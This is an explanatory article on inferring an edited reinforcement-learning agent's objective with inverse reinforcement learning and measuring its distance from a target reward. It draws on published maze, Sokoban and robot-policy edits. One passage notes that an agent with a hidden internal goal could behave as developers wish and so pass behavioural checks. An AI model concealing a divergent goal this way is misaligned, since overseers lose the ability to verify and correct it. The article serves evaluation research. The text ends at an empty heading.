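# Inferring an edited agent's objective from its behaviour and measuring its distance from a target reward

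## What the comparison asks, and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores each step, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total score. The agent is usually a neural network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which training sets, and its activations, which it computes from each input. Researchers can also change the weights or activations directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) overwrote one of 32,768 activations in a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The agent then often, but not always, moved towards the location they had chosen.

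An edited agent is a trained agent whose activations or weights someone has changed to give it a new goal, without further training on that goal. Suppose the agent used to go to place A, the researchers want it to seek place B, and after the edit it goes to B most of the time. The edit may have changed the agent's goal or only some of its actions. An agent with a new goal should reach B from an unfamiliar starting point and take a detour when the usual corridor is shut. If the edit only makes the agent turn left at one junction, it will do neither.

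Results on language models give some reason to suspect the smaller change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations. In the two settings they tested, the steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without a demonstration of the task in the prompt. Vectors scaled down to that size had very little effect. Steering changed the answers without recreating, at the steered layer, the activation the model normally produces when it does the task.

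One approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Researchers can then measure how far the inferred reward is from the target reward, the one they wanted the edit to make the agent pursue.

### The terms in one small world

In a simple example, an agent starts at a junction. Place A is one step to the left, place C is one step to the right, and place B is two steps ahead, at the end of a corridor. Each situation the agent can be in is a state, and each move open to it is an action. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action. Here every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor a step might fail one time in ten. The run ends when the agent reaches A, B or C.

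A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. Let the target reward be 10 for entering B, 4 for entering A and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, walking to B earns nothing on the first step and 10 on the second, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping into A earns 4 at once. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a discount factor, a reward and a rule for where runs start.

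A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected return J(π) is the average of G over the runs it produces. Always heading for B gives the highest possible expected return, 9. An edited agent that heads for B eight times in ten, and otherwise for A, has an expected return of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. The edited agent therefore has a regret of 1, and the unedited agent, which always went to A, has a regret of 5. Regret can also be used to compare two rewards, by taking the best policy under one and calculating its regret under the other. If a recovered reward ranked A above B, the best policy under it would go to A and have a regret of 5 under the target reward.

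A regret of 1 is equally consistent with an agent that now pursues B a little unreliably and with an agent that has its old goal and a new habit at the junction, so it doesn't show whether the edit changed the agent's goal.

Two rewards can differ in form and still favour the same policies. For example, doubling the target reward, so that entering B gives a reward of 20 and entering A gives 8, doubles every return but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Certain ways of shifting reward from one step to another also preserve the ranking. A useful distance should be zero for such pairs, because they express the same goal. A metric cannot do this, since it is zero only when two objects are identical. A pseudometric can be zero for different objects, but it still satisfies d(X, X) = 0, d(X, Y) = d(Y, X), and d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

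Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out a use for the last condition, the triangle inequality, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. When the true reward is hard to evaluate, an easier one within a distance ε of it will do, since the resulting error is at most ε. The same applies to the reward recovered from a retrained agent, meaning one trained in the ordinary way on the target reward. If that recovered reward is within 0.05 of the target, the edited agent's distance from it and its distance from the target differ by at most 0.05.

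### Why simpler tests fall short

A count of how often the edited agent reaches B covers only the states the agent visits. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three places, and the agent has learned the right first choice but swapped the second and third. The agent's record is perfect as long as the first choice is open, because it always goes there. If that place is blocked, the agent goes to the one the user likes least.

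Trained agents do behave like this. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

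Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define a level as non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. A perfect score on such levels cannot rule out the wrong goal, however many levels the researchers run. Including a few levels that separate the goals is not enough either. If these make up 1% of the total and returns range from 0 to 1, some policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level still scores within 0.01 of the best possible score.

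If an edited agent pursues the wrong goal, an obvious candidate is its old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then, in most cases, trained them further on a different one. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. After the second stage, the agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. That stage was three million steps of training rather than an edit, but it would be surprising if changing a few activations reliably erased more of the old goal than that training did.

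A high success rate can also hide a weaker tendency to pursue something other than the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language model in grid worlds that contained a key but no door to open. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They note that failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that keeps missing a goal may lack the skill to reach it.

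If counting successes is too narrow, one could infer a reward and measure its distance from the target, usually with the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) shows that this distance can be large between rewards that rank all policies identically and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. In the junction world, the target reward and its double are about 10.8 apart, although they rank all policies identically. A thousandth of the target reward is only about 0.02 from its own negative, under which B is the worst place to go. Scaling both rewards to a common size before subtracting would fix these examples, but it would not help where two equivalent rewards give their reward at different steps.

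A third option is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and score that policy with the target reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It has the same weakness as success counts, since the new policy may look right in the test environment and go wrong in another. It also "conflates errors in the reward with errors in policy optimization", as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) write in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*.

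That confusion can be severe. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learned reward can rank every pair of a language model's outputs correctly and still improve the model arbitrarily slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the model is likely to produce. A far less accurate reward can bring faster improvement. The proof of that comparison covers a simplified kind of policy, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. A poor result from the rollout method may therefore reflect the training run rather than a flaw in the recovered reward.

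The method can catch real faults. In one maze task, Gleave and colleagues used it to test two rewards from an IRL method that trains a reward and a policy together. The jointly trained policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 by the true reward, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently sound along the paths the first policies took and poor elsewhere, so an edited agent's good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the reward inferred from it is good. But training a policy for every reward is slow, and Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that it may be unsafe in settings such as healthcare and driving.

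### The steps of the full test

Comparing rewards directly doesn't require a new policy, but it does require choosing which transitions to compare them on.

1. Edit the trained agent's activations or weights, and keep an unedited copy.
2. Record the edited agent's states and actions from many starting points, including some where the old goal and the new one call for different moves.
3. Infer a reward from the record with IRL, under a stated behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into actions.
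4. Canonicalise the recovered reward and the target reward, replacing each with a standard representative of all the rewards equivalent to it.
5. Measure the distance between the two representatives with a pseudometric such as EPIC, DARD or STARC.
6. Compare the result with references, by taking the unedited agent and a retrained agent through the same steps.

A distance of 0.3 for the edited agent is hard to interpret without comparisons, such as 0.7 for the unedited agent and 0.25 for the retrained one. Using IRL to check a finished system is still uncommon, at least for language models. *IR³* (2026) proposes such an audit for models trained on human feedback and describes earlier use of this kind as limited.

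### What an implied objective is

An agent's implied objective is the set of reward functions under which its observed behaviour would make sense. The recovered reward is the one member of that set that an inference method returns. Neither describes the network's internals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between behaviour and internals in different terms. Its "behavioral objective" is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover, while its "mesa-objective" is the criterion that a network actually uses when it searches among options, if it searches at all.

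Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, they observe, since it perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does. Some reward will therefore always fit the edited agent. The fit is informative when the reward is simpler than a list of the agent's actions and predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Brown and Young found such a fit by giving each object a single score per agent. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back, although training had not required the agents to be consistent across such pairs.

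Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are objective facts about a system. On their view, attributing a goal only describes how well a formal model fits. In a maze without cheese, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese optimally. They also ask how finely to describe a goal, which is a fair question about an edited agent, since it might be heading for place B or for the end of whichever corridor it is in. Most of these objections don't rule out the comparison. Even if a recovered reward is only a fit, we can still test whether it predicts where the agent goes when A is blocked.

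Claims about a model's internals need to be tested with experiments on them. Shih and colleagues trained language models to write out the running state of a simple system, then altered the hidden representation of one written state while leaving the visible text alone. In two versions of the task, one model applied the next operation to the altered state in 80% and 91% of test cases. With equally complex random edits, this happened in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the operation, the result changed to match, which is good evidence that the model was computing from the edited value.

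A small reward distance supports only the conclusion that, in the recorded situations, the edited agent acted much as an agent pursuing the target reward would. Arghal and colleagues describe the case where this limit matters most. A system with a different internal goal may behave as its developers wish for as long as doing so serves that goal, and IRL applied to that behaviour could return the reward the developers hoped to find.

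## Which objectives behaviour cannot tell apart

A recovered reward may differ from the target reward because the agent has a different goal, or because the two rewards express the same goal in different ways. More data doesn't always show which. The problem predates IRL, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could work out a system's cost function from its optimal control policy. Whether an observer can do this depends on how the agent chooses its actions and how much of its behaviour the observer sees.

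### Potential shaping

Researchers often add extra rewards to guide an agent's learning, for example for getting closer to a goal. Potential shaping does this without changing the goal. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is 0 wherever a run ends. It then adds to every reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

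For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the new return is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes. The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and after n steps only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. The last part is 0 if the run has ended and shrinks towards 0 if it goes on for ever, so

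G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The return of every run from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount. Every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

In the junction world, shaping the reward with a potential of 3 at the junction and 6 in the corridor makes the reward for stepping into the corridor 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, and the reward for going on to B 10 − 6 = 4. Entering A gives 1 and entering C gives −3. The returns for B, A and C are 6, 1 and −3, each 3 less than the original 9, 4 and 0. The shaped reward therefore favours exactly the same behaviour as the target, although someone reading it might conclude that the agent likes corridors.

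*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. It also proved the converse, that any other addition to the reward changes the optimal policies under some dynamics.

A bonus of 3 for stepping into the corridor, not derived from a potential, shows why the converse holds. If the corridor is one-way, the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, since going to B returns 3 + 9 = 12 and going to A still returns 4. But if the agent can walk back to the junction, it can collect the bonus on every second step, for a return of 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + …, or about 15.8. The best policy is then to pace back and forth and never reach B. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to additions of this kind. With potential shaping, pacing gains nothing, because walking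 back cancels the reward the agent gained by entering the corridor.

### Scaling and redistribution

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, also preserves the ranking of policies, as with the doubled target reward.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It matters when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step to the left reaches A nine times in ten and otherwise slides the agent into C:

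- Target reward: 4 for A and 0 for C, an expected reward of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6.
- Redistributed reward: 2 for A and 18 for C, an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6.

The 18 applies only when the agent steps left and slides into C. An agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes, so every policy keeps the same expected return. A transition with probability 0 can have any reward.

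Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) introduced this transformation in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Earlier analyses mostly missed it because their rewards depended only on the current state, or on the state and action. Redistribution is only possible if the reward can also depend on the state the agent reaches next.

### The soft Bellman identity

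How much an observer can learn from behaviour depends on the behavioural model. A common model in IRL is a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is λH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action and λ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the action probabilities more even, while at a temperature near 0 the agent almost always takes the best action.

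Economists derived the same pattern of choices from a different model, in which the agent always picks the best option but hidden random shocks change the value of each option from moment to moment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a proof that the two models predict identical behaviour when the shocks follow a particular distribution, so no record of behaviour can show which one is right.

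To see what the record does contain, let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s. Let V(s) be the highest total the agent can expect from s onwards, including the bonuses. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

In state s the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)]

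At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This requires the bracket to have the same value for every action. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the whole sum equals that common value, and the maximised sum is V(s) by definition. So Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s) = V(s), and rearranging gives the soft Bellman identity:

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The temperature times the log-probability of an action equals the action's reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

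The right-hand side is the reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the scaled log-policy on the left is a valid recovered reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves this result. An observer who knows the policy and the temperature can compute this reward without estimating anything else.

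An example is a soft-optimal agent with the target reward and a temperature of 2, in a junction world with a one-way corridor. The values of stepping ahead, left and right are 9, 4 and 0, so the agent chooses these moves with probabilities of about 91.5%, 7.5% and 1.0%. The value of the junction is 9.18. The log-policy reward is therefore −0.18 for stepping ahead, −5.18 for stepping left and −9.18 for stepping right. It is 0 for the last step into B, because that is the agent's only possible move in the corridor.

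So a reward that gives nothing for reaching B fits the behaviour of a B-seeking agent perfectly. It also ranks policies correctly, because its returns for going to B, A and C (−0.18, −5.18 and −9.18) are each 9.18 below the true return.

Cao and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that fit. Choose any function v that gives a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal and v is its value function:

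r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

No other rewards fit. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The junction world has four moves, three at the junction and one in the corridor, so a reward for moves has four numbers. The policy gives only two independent numbers, because the three probabilities at the junction sum to 1 and the move in the corridor is certain. The two numbers that remain free are the values of the junction and the corridor.

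The bottle-cap example raised the worry that any behaviour will fit some reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes this precise by showing that fitting a policy to the data by maximum likelihood is equivalent to running a standard form of IRL over the matching log-policy rewards. Unless researchers restrict the form of the reward, IRL may only restate the agent's behaviour as a reward.

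The log-policy reward can still be useful. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and discount factor are the same as in the record. Under those conditions, it doesn't matter which reward in the set an inference method returns, as long as the distance ignores the differences between them. STARC does this because it depends only on how rewards order policies.

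### What each kind of record determines

Most of the results in the table come from Skalse and colleagues. All of them assume that the behavioural model is correct and that the record is unlimited.

| Evidence | What stays free | What the evidence fixes under the recorded dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Full soft-optimal policy, known temperature | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The order of all policies and the differences between their returns |
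| Full soft-optimal policy, unknown temperature | The same, plus positive scaling | The order of all policies |
| Runs of a soft-optimal policy | The same as for the full policy, plus any reward on transitions that no run can reach | The order of all policies from the recorded starting states |
| Full optimal policy, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best actions in each state |
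| Runs of an optimal policy | The same, plus almost any reward in states the agent doesn't visit | The best actions in the visited states |

When the temperature is unknown, behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward, because the agent's choices depend only on the ratio of value to temperature. If the target reward is doubled and the temperature is raised from 2 to 4, the agent still steps ahead 91.5% of the time. Van der Laan and colleagues set the temperature to 1 by convention for this reason.

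The first row also holds for another noisy agent, the Boltzmann-rational agent, which values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards and then chooses noisily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers this model and the optimal and soft-optimal models in a single framework.

The largest loss of information comes from moving to an optimal policy. A soft-optimal agent's mistakes are informative, since it makes costly ones less often than cheap ones. A perfect optimiser makes none, and an observer learns only that each chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. Formally, another reward R₂ fits if some function Ψ, acting as a new value function, satisfies

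E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal. Even a reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with whatever a perfect optimiser happens to do, although it would also make every other action optimal.

Suppose the agent always goes to B, which gives a reward of 9. The reward for entering A could then be 4, 8.9 or −100, since all are below 9. A is better than C if its reward is 4, but worse if it is −100. This is the ambiguity behind the swapped second and third choices in Gleave and colleagues' example. It is harmless if we only want an optimal policy for the same environment, but it is a serious problem for measuring the distance between rewards, because two rewards that both fit the observed behaviour may be far apart.

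States the agent doesn't visit cause a similar problem. If the agent is optimal, its behaviour shows only that the reward in those states isn't high enough to justify a detour. A soft-optimal agent eventually tries everything it can reach, but this may take a long time. The agent in the example steps towards C in about one run in a hundred. There is a 36% chance that it never does so in a sample of 100 runs, in which case the estimated log-policy reward for that move is minus infinity.

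### What happens when the dynamics change

The most important failure for an edited agent occurs when researchers use the recovered reward to predict behaviour in an altered environment. Suppose they rearrange the maze so that stepping ahead leads to A and stepping left leads into the corridor to B. The best policy under the target reward now steps left, for a return of 9. The log-policy reward from the old maze still gives −0.18 for stepping ahead and −5.18 for stepping left, so its best policy steps ahead to A, with a regret of 5 under the target reward.

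The log-policy reward fitted the old behaviour perfectly, but it rewarded the move rather than the place. No analysis of the old record alone can distinguish an agent that wants to reach B from one that steps ahead out of habit.

Redistribution can cause an equally large error. Suppose that in the slippery version of the world, a step left now slides into C half the time. The target reward gives that step an expected reward of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The redistributed reward gives it 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 10, which is more than the 9 available from B. The best policy under the redistributed reward therefore steps left, which has a regret of 9 − 2 = 7 under the target reward.

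Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the reward can be redistributed to give the affected actions any expected rewards while still fitting the old record as well as the true reward does. This result requires a reward that can depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to the state and action rules out such redistribution but does not solve the problem, because the log-policy reward meets that restriction and still failed in the rearranged maze.

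Potential shaping in its original form, which uses the potential of the actual next state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. But if the discount factor γ changes, the terms in the telescoping sum no longer cancel, and the shaped reward may favour different policies.

### Narrowing the set by assumption

Fixing part of the reward in advance can give a single answer. Economists often specify the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, whose cost was part of the model. Kang shows that the policy, dynamics and discount factor then determine every other reward, again for a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

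An anchor selects one member of the set, which is the true one only if the declared values are true. In the junction world, suppose researchers set the reward to 0 for stepping right and for the only move in the corridor. They would then recover 4 for A and 9 for stepping into the corridor. This orders the policies correctly but places the reward for B one step too early.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is a stronger restriction. According to Kang, this assumption determines a soft-optimal agent's reward up to a constant only if constant potentials are the only ones for which Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] is the same for every action in each state. Whether this condition holds depends on the dynamics. Adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other, relies on a state-only reward to separate the reward from the potential. Kang finds that this separation also requires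 deterministic dynamics, states that are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium.

A fixed time limit can also help identify the reward, because an agent that knows how many steps remain may act differently near the end, and each change provides new information. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that doesn't change over time can be determined up to a constant if the observer knows the policy at every step and any reward given at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and its possible action sequences must produce enough different patterns of time spent in each state.

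When the reward can change during a run, the ambiguity is greater because each time step has its own free value function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) resolves it with one of two assumptions. The sparsity prior selects a reward that switches as few times as possible, which the paper's algorithm finds exactly in polynomial time. The rank prior selects rewards built from as few underlying features as possible. That problem is much harder, so the paper solves a convex approximation. The sparsity prior might suit an agent whose edit takes effect halfway through a run.

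They tested both in small grid worlds. With the rank prior, they learned a reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two grids with new obstacles. In the grid with blocked paths, the resulting policy scored −1.252 on a log-likelihood measure, almost matching the −1.250 of the policy for the true reward. Two older methods scored −1.324 and −1.355.

A prior on the form of the reward does not remove the need for a large amount of data. On a grid of 25 cells, the algorithm with the sparsity prior recovered all five switches from the exact policy in runs of 50 steps. From samples, it needed 8 million runs to do the same, and with 200,000 runs it found only about one switch on average.

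### Narrowing the set with new environments

Observing the agent under different conditions can rule out rewards without assuming anything about their form. Suppose researchers could watch the agent from the example with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. The target reward and the log-policy reward fitted the first record equally well, but they now predict different behaviour. Under the target reward, B is worth 5 from the junction, so the agent should step ahead 59% of the time and left 36% of the time. The log-policy reward gives nothing for B, so the new discount factor doesn't change its predictions of 91.5% and 7.5%.

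Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies determine the reward up to a constant if the agent is soft-optimal for the same reward in both settings and the settings are "value-distinguishing". For discount factors γ and γ̃, with expectations E and Ẽ under the two dynamics, this means that the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. In other words, no real shaping in one setting can pass for shaping in the other. The condition usually holds when actions have varied effects, because there are then many more equations than unknowns.

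The one-way junction world doesn't quite meet the condition. The agent never returns to the junction, so adding the same amount to the rewards for all three moves there doesn't change its behaviour under either discount factor. A way back from the corridor would remove this remaining ambiguity. Even when the condition holds, if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the inferred reward.

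An agent's discount factor is normally part of its training, so researchers testing an edited agent can more easily change the maze. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much researchers could learn with complete control over the dynamics. Their method works even for a perfect optimiser, if its reward depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. The method first gives the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each time, to find the best and worst states. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

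Many of these choices can take place in the same environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The scale of the reward and a constant added to it remain unknown, but neither affects behaviour in the continuing environments studied.

In practice, researchers can rarely change more about an environment than the position of some walls. Amin and Singh tested this with simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they inferred the rewards from a single maze, their best result across all the mazes and settings they tried was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, and prove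 that this greedy approach needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

All these results assume that the agent adapts to each new environment to pursue one unchanging reward, which an edited agent may not do. But we can still learn about its objective from a failure to adapt. Suppose the edited agent still steps ahead 91.5% of the time in the rearranged maze, although this now takes it to A. A reward for stepping ahead explains the records from both mazes. No reward that depends only on the place the agent enters can explain both, because the route to B would have to be worth 5 more than A in the first maze and 5 less in the second.

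## Editing the agent and recording its behaviour

Researchers can use a record of behaviour to tell two objectives apart only if the objectives would lead to different actions in at least one recorded situation, and if they know when the edit was active. Published edits of trained agents show that either condition can easily fail.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini and colleagues' maze network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses among five actions, including staying still. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, which they call the historical goal location.

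The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In eleven of these channels, the positive activations follow the position of the cheese. The researchers edited one of the eleven, channel 55, by setting one activation to +5.5, at a location they chose, whenever the network computed an action.

Their measure of success is not a count of arrivals. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path from the start to any target square. The normalised path probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gives to the t correct moves along that path:

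P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

With the cheese removed, the edit to channel 55 scored 0.647 on average across all squares in 13 × 13 mazes. Editing all eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the researchers did not find all of the network's cheese-seeking circuits.

These scores reflect the probability of a right move at each step, so they are not success rates. An agent with a 0.9 probability of making the right move at each of 20 steps scores 0.9, but it completes the path without a wrong or wasted move only 12% of the time. In the other runs, it may still arrive later, after turning back.

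The score also depends heavily on the target's distance from the top-right path, which runs from the agent's starting point to the top-right corner. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a post by the same team, plots this relationship. With seven of the channels edited, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the path, below 0.3 at a distance of 25 steps, and around 0.2 from there to 50 steps. An agent choosing among its five actions at random would also score 0.2.

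When the single-activation edit failed on targets far from the path, the agent typically went to the historical goal location instead. The seven-channel edit made distant targets more likely than they were for the unedited agent, but often not by enough to outweigh the old goal. The 0.9 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent heading for the corner makes the same moves as one heading for a target on the way there.

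Mini and colleagues also tried a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Adding it should have strengthened cheese-seeking if the vector controlled how much the agent valued cheese, but it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

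The subtraction therefore seems mainly to have hidden the cheese from the agent. An agent that cannot detect cheese acts like one that gets no reward from it, so IRL would recover a reward that gives cheese no value in either case. Recording the cheese's true position at least shows what the agent was ignoring.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited a trained agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes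 could also answer "never". Each possible answer has its own vector of 32 numbers, which the researchers could add to the agent's activations for any square.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The unedited agent takes the short route. The edit had two parts:

- At every step, it added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route.
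- It added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, but only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

An edit succeeded if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, averaged over five sets of probes. For comparison, it also gives the rates for random vectors of similar size.

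| Layer | Walking, probe vectors | Walking, random vectors | Pushing, probe vectors | Pushing, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors had a surprisingly high success rate of around 30% in five of the six cases. Standard deviations reached 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked often and others hardly at all.

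The edit's effect lasted well beyond the next move. In the examples shown, four steps into the level, the probes detected a plan to take the long route, and the agent carried it out. But the agent still pushed every box onto a target, so its final goal had apparently not changed. A reward with a penalty for the short route or a bonus for the long one could explain the new behaviour.

Another result favours the penalty, at least for walking. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, the success rate fell sharply in the walking levels and less in the pushing levels. A good test would be a level in which the long route leads nowhere useful, since only an agent with a bonus for that route should still take it.

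### A changed action without a changed goal

In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn about judging an edit by how much it changes an agent's actions. They studied Motus, a robot policy that predicts a short video of the near future along with its next 16 arm commands. In simulation, they gave it the same scene with two instructions, one naming a red block and the other a blue block. They then replaced the internal representation of the near future in one run with the corresponding representation from the other run, the donor. They kept the camera images, the robot's state and the random noise the same.

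The replacement changed the commanded joint angles by a root-mean-square average of 0.030 radians. A scrambled replacement of the same size changed them by only 0.003 radians, so the policy was responding to the content of the representation. To test whether the change favoured the donor's goal, the robot's gripper positions were calculated from the commands and their distances to the two blocks were compared. The preference moved towards the donor's block by 0.56 mm on average, but the 95% interval (−0.02 to 1.30 mm) includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that the replacement transferred the donor's goal.

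This was a weak test of whether a goal can be transferred, because Motus mostly doesn't follow its instructions. Changing the instruction itself moved the preference by only 2.5 mm. In a companion experiment, Motus touched the requested block first in 40% of trials, but it followed both instructions in only one of 40 pairs. The predicted videos clearly showed different targets in only two comparisons, so the donor run rarely contained a different goal to transfer. The researchers also didn't run the robot with the altered commands. The result doesn't rule out a small effect on the goal. Measuring only joint angles would have made the edit look successful.

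### Holding the edit fixed

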